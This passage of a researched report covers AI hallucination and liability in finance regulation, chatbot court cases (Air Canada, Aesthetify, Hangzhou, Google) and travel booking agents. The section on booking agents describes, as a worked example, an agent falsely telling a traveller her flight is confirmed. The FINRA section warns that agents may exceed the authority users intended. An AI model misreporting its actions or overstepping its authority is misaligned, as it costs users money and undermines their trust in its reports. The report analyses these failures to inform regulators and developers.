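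Mills's first recommendation was that the FCA review the use of general chatbots within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The review should examine how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how existing rules apply when a conversation moves from information to advice. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to change which activities it regulates, or make no changes. Mills also points to an intermediate option, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation.

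International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes mostly favourable reactions from finance firms and lawyers. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and advisers, stressed the need for "a level playing field for regulated firms". PIMFA's members would benefit if chatbots had to follow the same rules. Greg Davies of the behavioural finance company Oxford Risk doubted that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would close the advice gap.

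Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave its response on 19 October in a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked providers of general AI tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information, but the FCA set no deadline. It also published examples of good practice for firms, which add no new requirements.

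A disclaimer could correct the belief that a chatbot's answers carry legal protection. It would do less about the errors themselves, because the same notice would appear above the correct £60,000 allowance and the invented five-year rule, and savers couldn't use it to tell which was false. The notice also costs the provider almost nothing when an answer is wrong, whereas an adviser who may have to pay compensation has a financial reason to check.

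If moving the perimeter made a chatbot's maker liable for every personal recommendation, the maker might program the model to refuse most questions about money. That would mostly hurt savers without an adviser, who would lose help that is often useful. A narrower rule could require chatbots to show the official source and date for any tax limit they state. This would make the five-year mistake easier to spot while still letting chatbots answer.

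### How an invented figure reaches a client report

Brokers and banks also use language models in their own work. The most common use of generative AI among US brokers is summarising documents and extracting information from them, according to *GenAI*, a chapter in the annual oversight report that the regulator FINRA published in December 2025. A summary that misrepresents its source can enter a client's report early and look more trustworthy at each later step in preparing the report.

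In this invented example, an investment bank is valuing a company with several divisions:

1. An analyst uploads the company's annual report and asks for a table of revenue and profit margin by division. The report gives no margin for one division, and the model fills the gap with 18%.
2. The analyst pastes the table into a spreadsheet, where the invented 18% looks just like the figures from the audited accounts.
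3. The spreadsheet multiplies 18% by the division's revenue of £200 million to get a profit of £36 million. It values the division at ten times its profit, or £360 million.
4. A second AI tool turns the spreadsheet into slides and describes the division as highly profitable.
5. A director compares the slides with the spreadsheet, finds that they match and sends them to the client.

If the true margin is 14%, the division makes £28 million and is worth £280 million by the same method. The client's report overvalues it by £80 million, although every formula is correct. The director checked the slides, but against a document that already contained the error.

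To catch the mistake, someone has to look for the 18% in the annual report and find that it isn't there. This is quick for one number but slow for the hundreds in a typical valuation. A bank could make checking easier by requiring a page reference beside every extracted figure and telling the model to write "not stated" when a figure isn't in the source. Similar instructions reduced serious hallucinations in the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues tested but did not eliminate them.

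### What finance professionals report

In a survey published in September 2026, 62% of finance professionals believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The survey came from Macabacus, a New York company whose software helps finance teams produce spreadsheets and presentations (Randall, 2026, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*).

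That headline overstates the survey's findings. The 62% is a share of people, several of whom may work at the same firm, and they reported what they believed. The question covered errors that reached internal decision-makers as well as clients, and it included every kind of AI error, even omissions and formatting mistakes. Of those who thought an error had got through, 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed", or about 29% of everyone surveyed. Those people were guessing, though perhaps realistically.

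Macabacus approached its 75,000 users, but Randall's article doesn't give the number who replied. People who have seen AI go wrong may be more likely to answer such a survey. The company also benefits from the conclusion that firms need better checks built into their software. The result is a useful sign that professionals distrust their own review process, but it is a poor estimate of how often clients receive false figures.

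Its findings about working habits are more informative, because people can report their habits directly. Most respondents (87%) used AI at least weekly for financial models and presentations, and 85% spent half an hour or more checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. Only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand checks and a structured review. Among the frequent users, 36% worked at firms with no safeguards.

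Among junior staff, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of senior staff. Randall worries that this gap lets errors through. It could also help, since a sceptical director has more reason to look closely. But directors usually see the finished slides, not the annual report the junior analyst worked from. When asked what would raise their confidence, 27% of respondents wanted a full record of what AI had changed, which would let a director see where the 18% figure came from.

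There appears to be no well-documented case of a hallucination in a bank's or broker's client work causing a loss. The nearest example is from consulting, where Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report, which cited research that doesn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government said the recommendations were unaffected, so the known consequences were the refund and the damage to Deloitte's reputation.

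Outsiders could find Deloitte's mistakes because the government published the report, but a bank's valuation usually goes to one client under a confidentiality agreement. The bank can privately correct any wrong figure the client notices. If nobody notices the error, the client may blame a resulting loss on bad luck.

### What FINRA expects of brokers

FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral and has no separate rulebook for AI, so a broker has the same duties whether a person or a language model writes a client's report. FINRA first spelled this out for generative AI in June 2024, in Regulatory Notice 24-09, which reminded firms of their existing obligations without creating new ones.

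Two binding rules matter most for hallucinations. The first, FINRA Rule 3110, requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. If the firm uses AI in that system, for example to scan employees' emails for misconduct, FINRA suggests that the firm's procedures address the model's reliability and accuracy. Otherwise, misconduct could go unnoticed because the model falsely reported finding none.

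Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced and prohibits false or misleading claims. A qualified supervisor generally has to approve material before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A broker can't defend an invented return on an investment by blaming the software. But when a chatbot writes a new answer for each customer, its answers are hard to approve in advance because there is no finished text for the supervisor to read. The firm has to test the chatbot beforehand and check samples of its answers later.

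The December 2025 chapter adds practical suggestions:

- Test a model's reliability and accuracy before using it.
- Store prompts and outputs, and record which version of the model was in use.
- Have people review outputs and check regularly for errors.
- Limit what AI agents can do, and track their actions and decisions.

The log would help most after someone finds an error. If a client questions the 18% margin, the firm can find the prompt, see that the source did not contain the figure and search for other tables from the same model. FINRA warns that an agent's long chains of steps can make this tracing difficult, and that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them.

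FINRA says firms "may want to consider" these suggestions, and it sets no maximum error rate. Ignoring all of them doesn't in itself break a rule, but a firm that did so would struggle to argue after a serious error that its supervision had been reasonable. FINRA's recent annual reports have come out around the turn of the year, so the next one may soon update this advice.

### Bank rules on model risk

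Banks had rules for dealing with faulty models long before ChatGPT. A bank might use one model to predict which borrowers will default and another to estimate its losses in a recession, and a mistake in either can cost millions. In 2011 US bank regulators issued guidance (SR 11-7) that asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document how each one works and have people other than its developers test it. Regulators have since been reviewing their approach, so the details may have changed.

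SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A language model that estimates a borrower's chance of default fits this definition. One that summarises a loan application in prose fits less clearly, although an invented salary in the summary could lead to the same bad loan. A bank that reads the definition narrowly could leave its summariser out of the inventory. (The EU's AI Act, covered in a later section, has its own duties for AI that assesses people's creditworthiness.)

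The usual tests also work better for predictions than for generated text. If a credit model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank can see that the model is wrong. A summary has no later outcome to compare it with, so the bank has to check summaries by hand. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain a serious error, it would have to check about 300 random summaries and find none. It would have to repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model.

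British regulators face the same problem. Mills writes that checking a model at a single point in time doesn't always deal well with hallucinations or later changes in its behaviour. He wants the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, to support better methods and continuous monitoring. Smaller firms without a model-risk department would need a simpler version.

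### Technology-neutral rules and their critics

Mills concludes that the UK's overall framework remains sound. The firms that responded to him wanted to know how the present rules apply to AI, and did not ask for a different framework. There is a good case for this approach. More than 20 leading models came out between the start of Mills's review in late 2025 and its publication. A rule written for one of them could have been out of date before it took effect. A duty to give suitable advice applies whichever model a firm uses, and it leaves the firm with the cost of its mistakes. Companies in other industries can also be liable for what their chatbots tell customers, as the Air Canada case in the next section shows.

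Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral frameworks are still sufficient as AI improves, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. One reason they may not be is that a neutral rule sets the required result without specifying how much checking is enough. A broker who reads every AI summary and one who reads one in a hundred could both claim reasonable supervision. They may not learn whose checking was sufficient until FINRA investigates an error.

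Regulators who supervise firms one at a time can also miss errors that many firms share. Mills warns that firms relying on the same few models may behave in similar ways. An error about pensions in one of these models could mislead the clients of many firms at once, and regulators would have to combine the firms' reports to see the pattern, as ECRI hopes to do for hospitals. In her October speech, Rusu said reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses.

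The technology-neutral approach works best for licensed firms, which already have a duty to the client and are mainly unsure how to fulfil it. It does much less for the saver with the £10,000 tax charge, because the rules apply only to those who carry out a regulated activity and, on the FCA's reading, ChatGPT's maker doesn't. More detailed standards for checking AI would improve the work of banks and brokers, but only a change to the regulatory perimeter or stronger use of consumer law could give this saver someone to claim against.

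## Air Canada's chatbot and who pays for a false promise

A customer misled by a company's own chatbot is in a stronger position than a saver who gets a false pension rule from ChatGPT, who probably has nobody to claim against under financial rules. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, $812.02 because the chatbot on its website gave him a wrong answer. (Amounts in the Canadian cases are in Canadian dollars.) Nobody has established that the chatbot hallucinated, although many articles present this as the case in which a company had to pay for an AI hallucination.

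### From the chatbot's answer to the claim

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares after a death in the immediate family, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's answer to a question about them. According to the answer, customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

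The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with a different rule, under which the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards.

Moffatt bought a full-price ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before the flight home. At least half of the trip was still to come, so the request may have been partly in time even under the rule on the linked page. The decision does not address this.

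Air Canada did not pay the refund. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree, and Moffatt claimed $880. Without the screenshot, the claim might have failed for lack of proof.

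### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business liable for a loss it causes by carelessly giving a customer false information. The claim has five elements, and Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of them:

| Element | Why Moffatt succeeded |
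|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The answer contradicted the airline's own policy |
| The company was negligent in making it | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
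| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price |

The reasoning on negligence is thin. Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had written or tested the chatbot's answers, and relied mainly on the airline's failure to explain why the chatbot contradicted its own web page. A company that could show that it regularly tested its chatbot might have a stronger defense against negligence.

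Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. News reports often wrongly attribute that description to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had been chatting with a person, because businesses are generally liable for what employees tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

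The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The correct rule was only one click away, but a link on the words "bereavement fares" looks like an offer of more detail. A customer who already has a clear answer, including a deadline, has little reason to expect the linked page to contradict it.

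Air Canada's last defence relied on its tariff, the contract terms that apply to its tickets. It described these terms but did not give the tribunal a copy, so Rivers could not assess them. The case therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted term could protect an airline from its chatbot's mistakes.

### How $650.88 became $812.02

Moffatt's claim for $880 assumed that $380 would have covered the whole cost of each flight. Rivers accepted the $380, because Air Canada offered no other figure, but found that taxes and airport charges would have come on top. The correct sums are:

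| | To Toronto | To Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price Moffatt paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
| Price with a $380 fare plus taxes and charges | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 |

The tribunal awarded $650.88, which is $20 too little because of two arithmetic errors. The decision misstates the total Moffatt paid as $1,630.36 and the price of the cheaper ticket to Toronto as $474.23, and each error reduced the award by $10. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*.

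Damages for negligent misrepresentation are meant to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, which is not always the same as giving them what was promised. In Moffatt's case the two amounts were about the same, since a passenger who knew the real rule could have asked for the bereavement fare before flying. But suppose a chatbot wrongly offers a free upgrade to a passenger who has already bought a ticket and changes no plans because of the offer. That passenger has lost no money, and to recover anything would need to show that the offer was part of a contract.

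### Whether the chatbot hallucinated

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers defined a chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a user's input. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless describes the 90-day rule as a "fabricated" policy and discusses the case under a heading about AI hallucinations. The Language Log post *Legally binding hallucinations* (2024) makes the same assumption in its title.

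Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models already existed, so Air Canada could have been using one, but most customer-service chatbots at the time gave answers that staff had written in advance. The answer Moffatt received reads like one of those, because it included a link, a named form and an exact deadline. If staff did write it, the error was not a hallucination. An employee may have misunderstood the policy, or nobody may have updated an answer that was once correct.

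Negligent misrepresentation depends on whether the statement was false, whether the company took care and whether the customer reasonably relied on it, so a tribunal can decide a claim without knowing how the chatbot works. Lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law, which had focused on pre-programmed tools. If Air Canada's chatbot was pre-programmed, the decision added even less to that law.

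The technology matters more in deciding what counts as reasonable care. A wrong prewritten answer goes to every customer who asks, and the company can correct it by editing it once. A language model might produce the correct refund rule nine times and a made-up deadline the tenth, so a company would have to ask the same question many times to find the problem.

### How much weight the decision carries

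The Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online body that handles claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). Rivers decided the case from written evidence, without an oral hearing. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a higher court can review them. For example, the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) arose from a request to review the tribunal's decision in another airline dispute. A company that submitted its contract terms and test records could also argue that its case differed from Air Canada's.

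Lawyers keep citing the decision anyway, partly because there are so few others. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha still used it to begin their discussion of South African law in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (October 2026). *The emerging common law of chatbots* (June 2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, found no similar case that a US court had decided.

### A German clinic and a Chinese promise

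A German ruling of 12 May 2026 is better evidence of how courts treat actual hallucinations. The cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify had an AI chatbot on its website. When someone asked whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes, although neither had completed any specialist training. In reply to further questions, it also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

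The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify said that its chatbot had learned only from the company's own material, such as web pages and answers to common questions, and both sides agreed that this material contained no false titles. If Aesthetify's account is right, this was a clear failure of grounding, because the chatbot invented qualifications despite having accurate documents.

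Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. The court disagreed, because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it told customers. After the complaint, the company had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court added that the company should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and could have taken these steps before launch. The filter was crude, however, because it presumably also stopped the chatbot from using the word for doctors Aesthetify advertised who really were specialists.

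The court banned the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. No patient had to show a loss, because the case was about misleading advertising, not compensation. Eckert (2026) writes in *Liability for AI* that the ruling puts the risk of hallucination on the business using the chatbot, at least under unfair competition law. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

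A Chinese company won a case over a much more explicit promise. In June 2025 a man used an AI app to look up a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, holding that an AI has no legal capacity to express an intention, so its promise did not bind the company. Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed.

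The outcome differed from Air Canada's, but both decisions turned partly on whether the company had been careful. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and ask whether the provider was at fault. Providers have so far won such cases when they could show clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards. Air Canada showed the tribunal neither. An airline can also be expected to know its own refund rules better than an AI company knows the campuses of every university.

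Some companies pay without a court ruling. In 2026 the AI chatbot of a BMW dealership in Toronto offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, enough to clear what he owed on it, and called his counteroffer of $28,000 reasonable, according to The Autopian. An employee then phoned to withdraw the offer. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that the dealership wanted to pay about $20,000. The dealership later honoured the chatbot's first offer, so no court had to decide whether there was a contract. The customer would have had a reasonable case, because the offer was plausible and courts are most reluctant to enforce an offer when the other side must have known it was a mistake.

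### How disclaimers have fared

Companies often respond to these claims by arguing that customers should know AI makes mistakes and should check its answers. A court in Munich considered this argument on 28 May 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had associated two publishing companies with subscription scams, although none of the pages they linked to connected the publishers with the dubious firm involved. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

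The court, LG München I (2026), answered that people are normally still responsible for a statement they make, even if others could disprove it through further research. It also said the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google also suggested that liability would make AI in search engines unworkable, but the court found that Google had offered no evidence for this. The order is interim, and Google plans to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling as the kind of accountability AI companies should face.

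| Case | What the company argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2024 | The correct rule was on a linked page | Rejected |
| Aesthetify, 2026 | People know that chatbots make mistakes, and the doctors' online profiles were correct | Rejected, but not final in June 2026 |
| Google, 2026 | Users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly | Rejected in an interim ruling |
| Hangzhou, 2026 | It had warned users and taken reasonable precautions | Accepted |

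None of the three losing companies relied on a prominent warning beside the false answer, so the table does not prove that such warnings fail to protect companies in Canada or Germany. But the German courts' reasoning would be hard to overcome. The court in Hamm found that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it. Similarly, an airline that wants customers to use its chatbot instead of phoning cannot reasonably expect them to phone to check every answer.

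A warning protects a company even less against claims from people who never used the chatbot. Google's summary harmed the Munich publishers because other people might rely on it, although the publishers themselves had not. In a similar case pending in the United States, a company seeks more than $100 million from Google over an AI-generated statement that it says led customers to cancel contracts. A federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel.

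A 2025 California law, AB 316, rules out one of Air Canada's arguments. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that the customer was partly at fault. A court might therefore reduce the compensation of a customer who ignored a clear disclaimer. Customers may also have rights under the consumer laws that cover travel bookings or, in Europe, under product liability law.

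## Flights, hotels and places that do not exist

Air Canada's wrong answer cost Jake Moffatt a few hundred dollars, but false travel information can also strand people on a mountain or keep them off a flight. In several documented cases, AI has sent travellers to places that don't exist or given them wrong timetables and visa rules. AI agents that book trips could also report a flight or room that they never booked. There appears to be no well-documented case of an invented flight booking, but buying a ticket involves several steps at which an agent could make this mistake.

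### Invented places and a wrong last cable car

Two tourists in Peru showed a local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a screenshot of their plan to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". The canyon does not exist. Gongora Meza said its name combined two places unrelated to the description. The pair had spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road without a guide or a real destination, according to ZME Science's *Why Trusting AI to Plan Your Vacation Could Be a Total Disaster*, which retells a BBC report. Gongora Meza warned that such mistakes are dangerous in the Andes, where hikers at 4,000 metres have little oxygen and no phone signal.

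The OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists physical injury among the harms. But the guide's account mentions only wasted money and danger. AI generated the entry's summary and classification, so the entry is weak evidence that anyone was hurt.

In Tasmania, an invented place could mislead travellers who had never used a chatbot. The tour company Tasmania Tours published an AI-generated article that recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs" as a "tranquil haven" and a favourite of hikers, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. Weldborough is a village of 33 people with no hot springs. Euronews reports that the article listed the invented springs alongside the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, which probably made them more believable.

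The false article apparently dates from July 2025, but the AI Incident Database (2026) found no report of the problem before January 2026. By then the owner of the village hotel was getting about five calls a day about the springs, and visitors were arriving to look for them, according to OutKick's *AI-Generated Travel Blog Sends Tourists Flocking To Hot Springs That Don't Exist*. The known harm was wasted time and travel to a village about 110 km from Launceston, the nearest city. Scott Hennessey, who owns the tour company, said he had outsourced the marketing and normally reviewed each post, but that this one went out while he was abroad.

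ChatGPT told Dana Yao that the last cable car down Mount Misen, on the Japanese island of Miyajima, left at 17:30, but the service had already closed, leaving Yao's party stuck at the top. The error may have come from an old timetable. In July 2026 the operator, Miyajima Ropeway, listed the last descent at 16:30, but *Se rendre à Miyajima*, an older French leaflet from Visit Miyajima Japan that is still online, gives 17:30 for most of the year.

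If ChatGPT learned the time from a source like this leaflet, it repeated an outdated fact rather than inventing one. The danger is the same, because anyone who misses the last car may have to walk down a mountain in the dark. Grounding would help only if the search found the operator's current hours rather than the leaflet. ZME Science describes a similar case in which AI sent a family to Laurel Falls in the Smoky Mountains, although the trail had been closed for 18 months.

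### Wrong answers about visas

Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference after ChatGPT told him that he didn't need a visa for Chile, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025). A model could get such a rule wrong by inventing it, repeating an old one or applying the rule for another nationality, and the traveller would see an equally confident "no" in each case.

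When the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa for Puerto Rico, it correctly said no but didn't mention that Spanish visitors need an ESTA, an online authorisation to travel to the United States and its territories. The airline refused to let her and her partner board. Ata's *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral* reports that their video about it drew more than 6.1 million views. But View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa* says the mistake did not disrupt their trip very much, so the view count is a poor measure of the harm.

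A travel writer for Upgraded Points could not get a boarding pass for Honduras after relying on an AI answer that no visa was necessary. Airlines check documents before departure because they may have to pay a fine and fly the passenger back if a country refuses entry. This check stops most visa errors before the border, but usually too late for the passenger to get a visa and catch the flight.

These accounts can't show how often AI gets visa rules wrong, because travellers rarely post about correct answers. There is better evidence of how many people are exposed to the risk. In May 2026 the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT) surveyed 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30 and found that one in three had used AI to plan overseas travel. In DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), the assistant minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, accepted that people would use AI but advised them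 to check its answers on Smartraveller, the government's travel advice site. Surveys by companies that sell tours or human travel advice need more caution, because these companies gain if travellers distrust chatbots.

### How an agent can report a booking it never made

Buying a flight usually takes five steps, although some airlines combine them or take payment earlier:

| Step | What happens | What the traveller has if the process stops here |
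|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent finds flights and prices, sometimes from stored data that are out of date | Nothing |
| Price check | The airline confirms that it still has a seat at that price | A quote |
| Reservation | The airline's system creates a booking record with a six-character code | A seat on hold for a limited time |
| Payment | The bank approves the charge | A seat on hold and a pending charge |
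| Ticket issue | The airline, or an agency acting for it, issues an electronic ticket with a 13-digit number | A valid ticket |

Suppose an AI agent tries to buy a £180 flight from London to Lisbon. The airline creates a reservation with the code K7QX2M and holds the seat until midnight, and the bank approves the payment. The agent's software then requests a ticket but gets no reply within 30 seconds. The model has the reservation code, the payment approval and an error message, and it writes, "Your flight is confirmed. Your code is K7QX2M."

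This is a false report of action. No ticket exists, so the airline cancels the reservation at midnight. The traveller learns this at the airport and pays £420 for another seat. Even if the bank releases the original £180, she is £240 worse off.

A model can confirm a flight booking that has not been made because conversations about buying a flight usually end with a confirmation, which makes one a likely continuation of the text. Badly designed software makes this mistake more likely. For example, a booking system may return "OK" when it has received a request but not yet completed it, and the model may take this as proof that the flight is booked.

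When a purchase times out, the airline may have issued the ticket even though its reply was lost. If the agent repeats the purchase, the traveller could pay for two tickets, so the agent should look up the existing reservation before trying again. Developers can also attach a unique number to each purchase, so that a booking system designed to recognise it returns the first result instead of selling another seat.

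An agent can also complete every step of a booking and still book the wrong trip. According to Jetsetter Guide's *AI Travel Risks*, the booking technology company Travelport has warned about wrong-city bookings, using Birmingham as an example. Travelport has an interest in stressing the value of traditional booking systems, but the city's name is ambiguous. A traditional booking site uses fixed airport codes, such as BHX for Birmingham in England and BHM for Birmingham in Alabama, while a language model that has only the name may pick the wrong city.

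### Checking a booking with the airline

A reservation code identifies a booking record, but it doesn't prove that anyone has paid or that the airline has issued a ticket. In the Lisbon example, the traveller could have entered K7QX2M on the airline's website that afternoon and found her name, the correct flight and a held seat. To discover the problem, she would have had to look for a ticket number. It normally appears on the electronic ticket receipt, and its first three digits identify the airline that issued the ticket (016 is United Airlines). Some low-cost airlines don't use ticket numbers, but their customers can check whether the airline's own site shows the booking as paid and confirmed.

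Online travel agencies issue their own booking references, which can make a valid booking look fake. Pine AI, a company that sells an AI assistant, says these references often have eight or more characters and will not work on the airline's website. A traveller who enters one there may see "No booking found" and needs to ask the agency for the airline's six-character code.

A program can run the same check through the airline's booking system. It should retrieve the record, compare the names, dates and airports with the traveller's request, and check that every flight has a valid ticket. In the safest design, ordinary software, not the model, displays a fixed confirmation, and only after the check succeeds. Otherwise it displays something like "Payment approved, but no ticket yet". SemaPLC, the system for writing factory control programs, similarly checks its agents' reports against a log.

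Travellers who phone to check a booking are safer taking the number from the airline's own website. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, reports that scammers have got fake call-centre numbers into Google's AI results and cheated travellers out of thousands of dollars. The risk is greatest when a booking has already gone wrong. In the forum post *AI Appears to Have Provided Fake Phone Number (Gemini/Condor)*, a traveller describes a booking on Condor's website that stopped at "97% complete", with an instruction to call customer service but no number. The traveller asked Google's Gemini for the number, and it apparently supplied a fake one.

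Scammers can also produce convincing confirmations without AI hallucinations. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Fake airline hotlines* shows an email from a fake customer service agent with an airline's logo and an invented booking reference and ticket number. Such numbers are therefore weak evidence of a real booking until they are matched to a record in the airline's own system.

Hotels don't issue tickets, so guests should ask the hotel whether it has their reservation. Even a genuine reservation can be for a hotel that doesn't exist. The Bulkhead Seat's *Travelers Say They Booked a Las Vegas Hotel That Didn’t Exist* reports that guests arrived in Las Vegas and learned that a nearby hotel, the OYO Hotel & Casino, would honour their bookings. The listing was at fault, and booking sites generally rely on information from hotels or distributors without checking that each property exists.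 An AI agent that checked the booking against the booking site would have found nothing wrong.

### Complaints, but no documented invented flight

The closest evidence of invented flight bookings comes from customer complaints. The Miami Herald describes a pattern of reviews saying that AI assistants called bookings "confirmed" while they were still pending. One reviewer said a bot advised paying first and applying a promotional code later, but a human employee then said this was impossible. The reviews are plausible, but nobody appears to have compared them with chat logs and airline records. A pending booking may also go through later, so the reviews don't show that anyone turned up for a flight without a ticket.

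*Hallucinated Bookings* (10 Minutes News for Hoteliers, 2026) offers weaker evidence than its title suggests. It describes an imaginary guest who arrives with a printed ChatGPT conversation and finds that the room doesn't exist. The real case it cites is that of the Weldborough hot springs.

Other accounts describe agents that failed without inventing a booking. *A Short Story About an AI Agent Rebooking my Flight* (madrobot9182, 2026) describes the two days a blogger spent with a booking site's AI agent after an airline cancelled one leg of a trip. The agent first said the airline's policy required rebooking the whole journey. It later said the new flight had to be within three days of the original date, and found none. The blogger then called the airline, and an employee changed the one leg in six minutes, free of charge. The agent's first statement about the policy was probably false,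 but the agent never claimed to have made the change.

Agents can also get bookings right. For Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a reporter asked the agent in the Comet browser to buy a Southwest Airlines ticket. The agent chose the requested flight and fare, waited for the reporter to approve them, and paid with a stored card. Southwest then sent its own confirmation email, which is much better evidence of a purchase than the agent's message.

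The lack of a documented case doesn't prove that invented bookings are rare. A traveller may notice the missing confirmation email and book again, or an agency may quietly refund the money and record a technical fault. Still, an invented flight should be easier to document than an error in a medical record, because the chat, the bank statement and the airline's records would all have a date and time.

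### What tests of booking agents measure

The best-known test of agents in airline customer service is tau-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in 2024. One model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The agent has to follow a written airline policy and use software tools to read and edit a mock booking database. The test then compares the final database with the correct result, so an agent that says it changed a flight but didn't will fail.

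In the original study, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 35% of the airline tasks. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% on the airline tasks in a successor test, tau2-bench. The tests differ, and both models are too old for their scores to show how well agents perform in late 2026.

A single success rate can also make an agent look more dependable than it is. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, an agent would complete four bookings in a row only 24% of the time ($0.7^4$). Tau-bench therefore also measures how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task.

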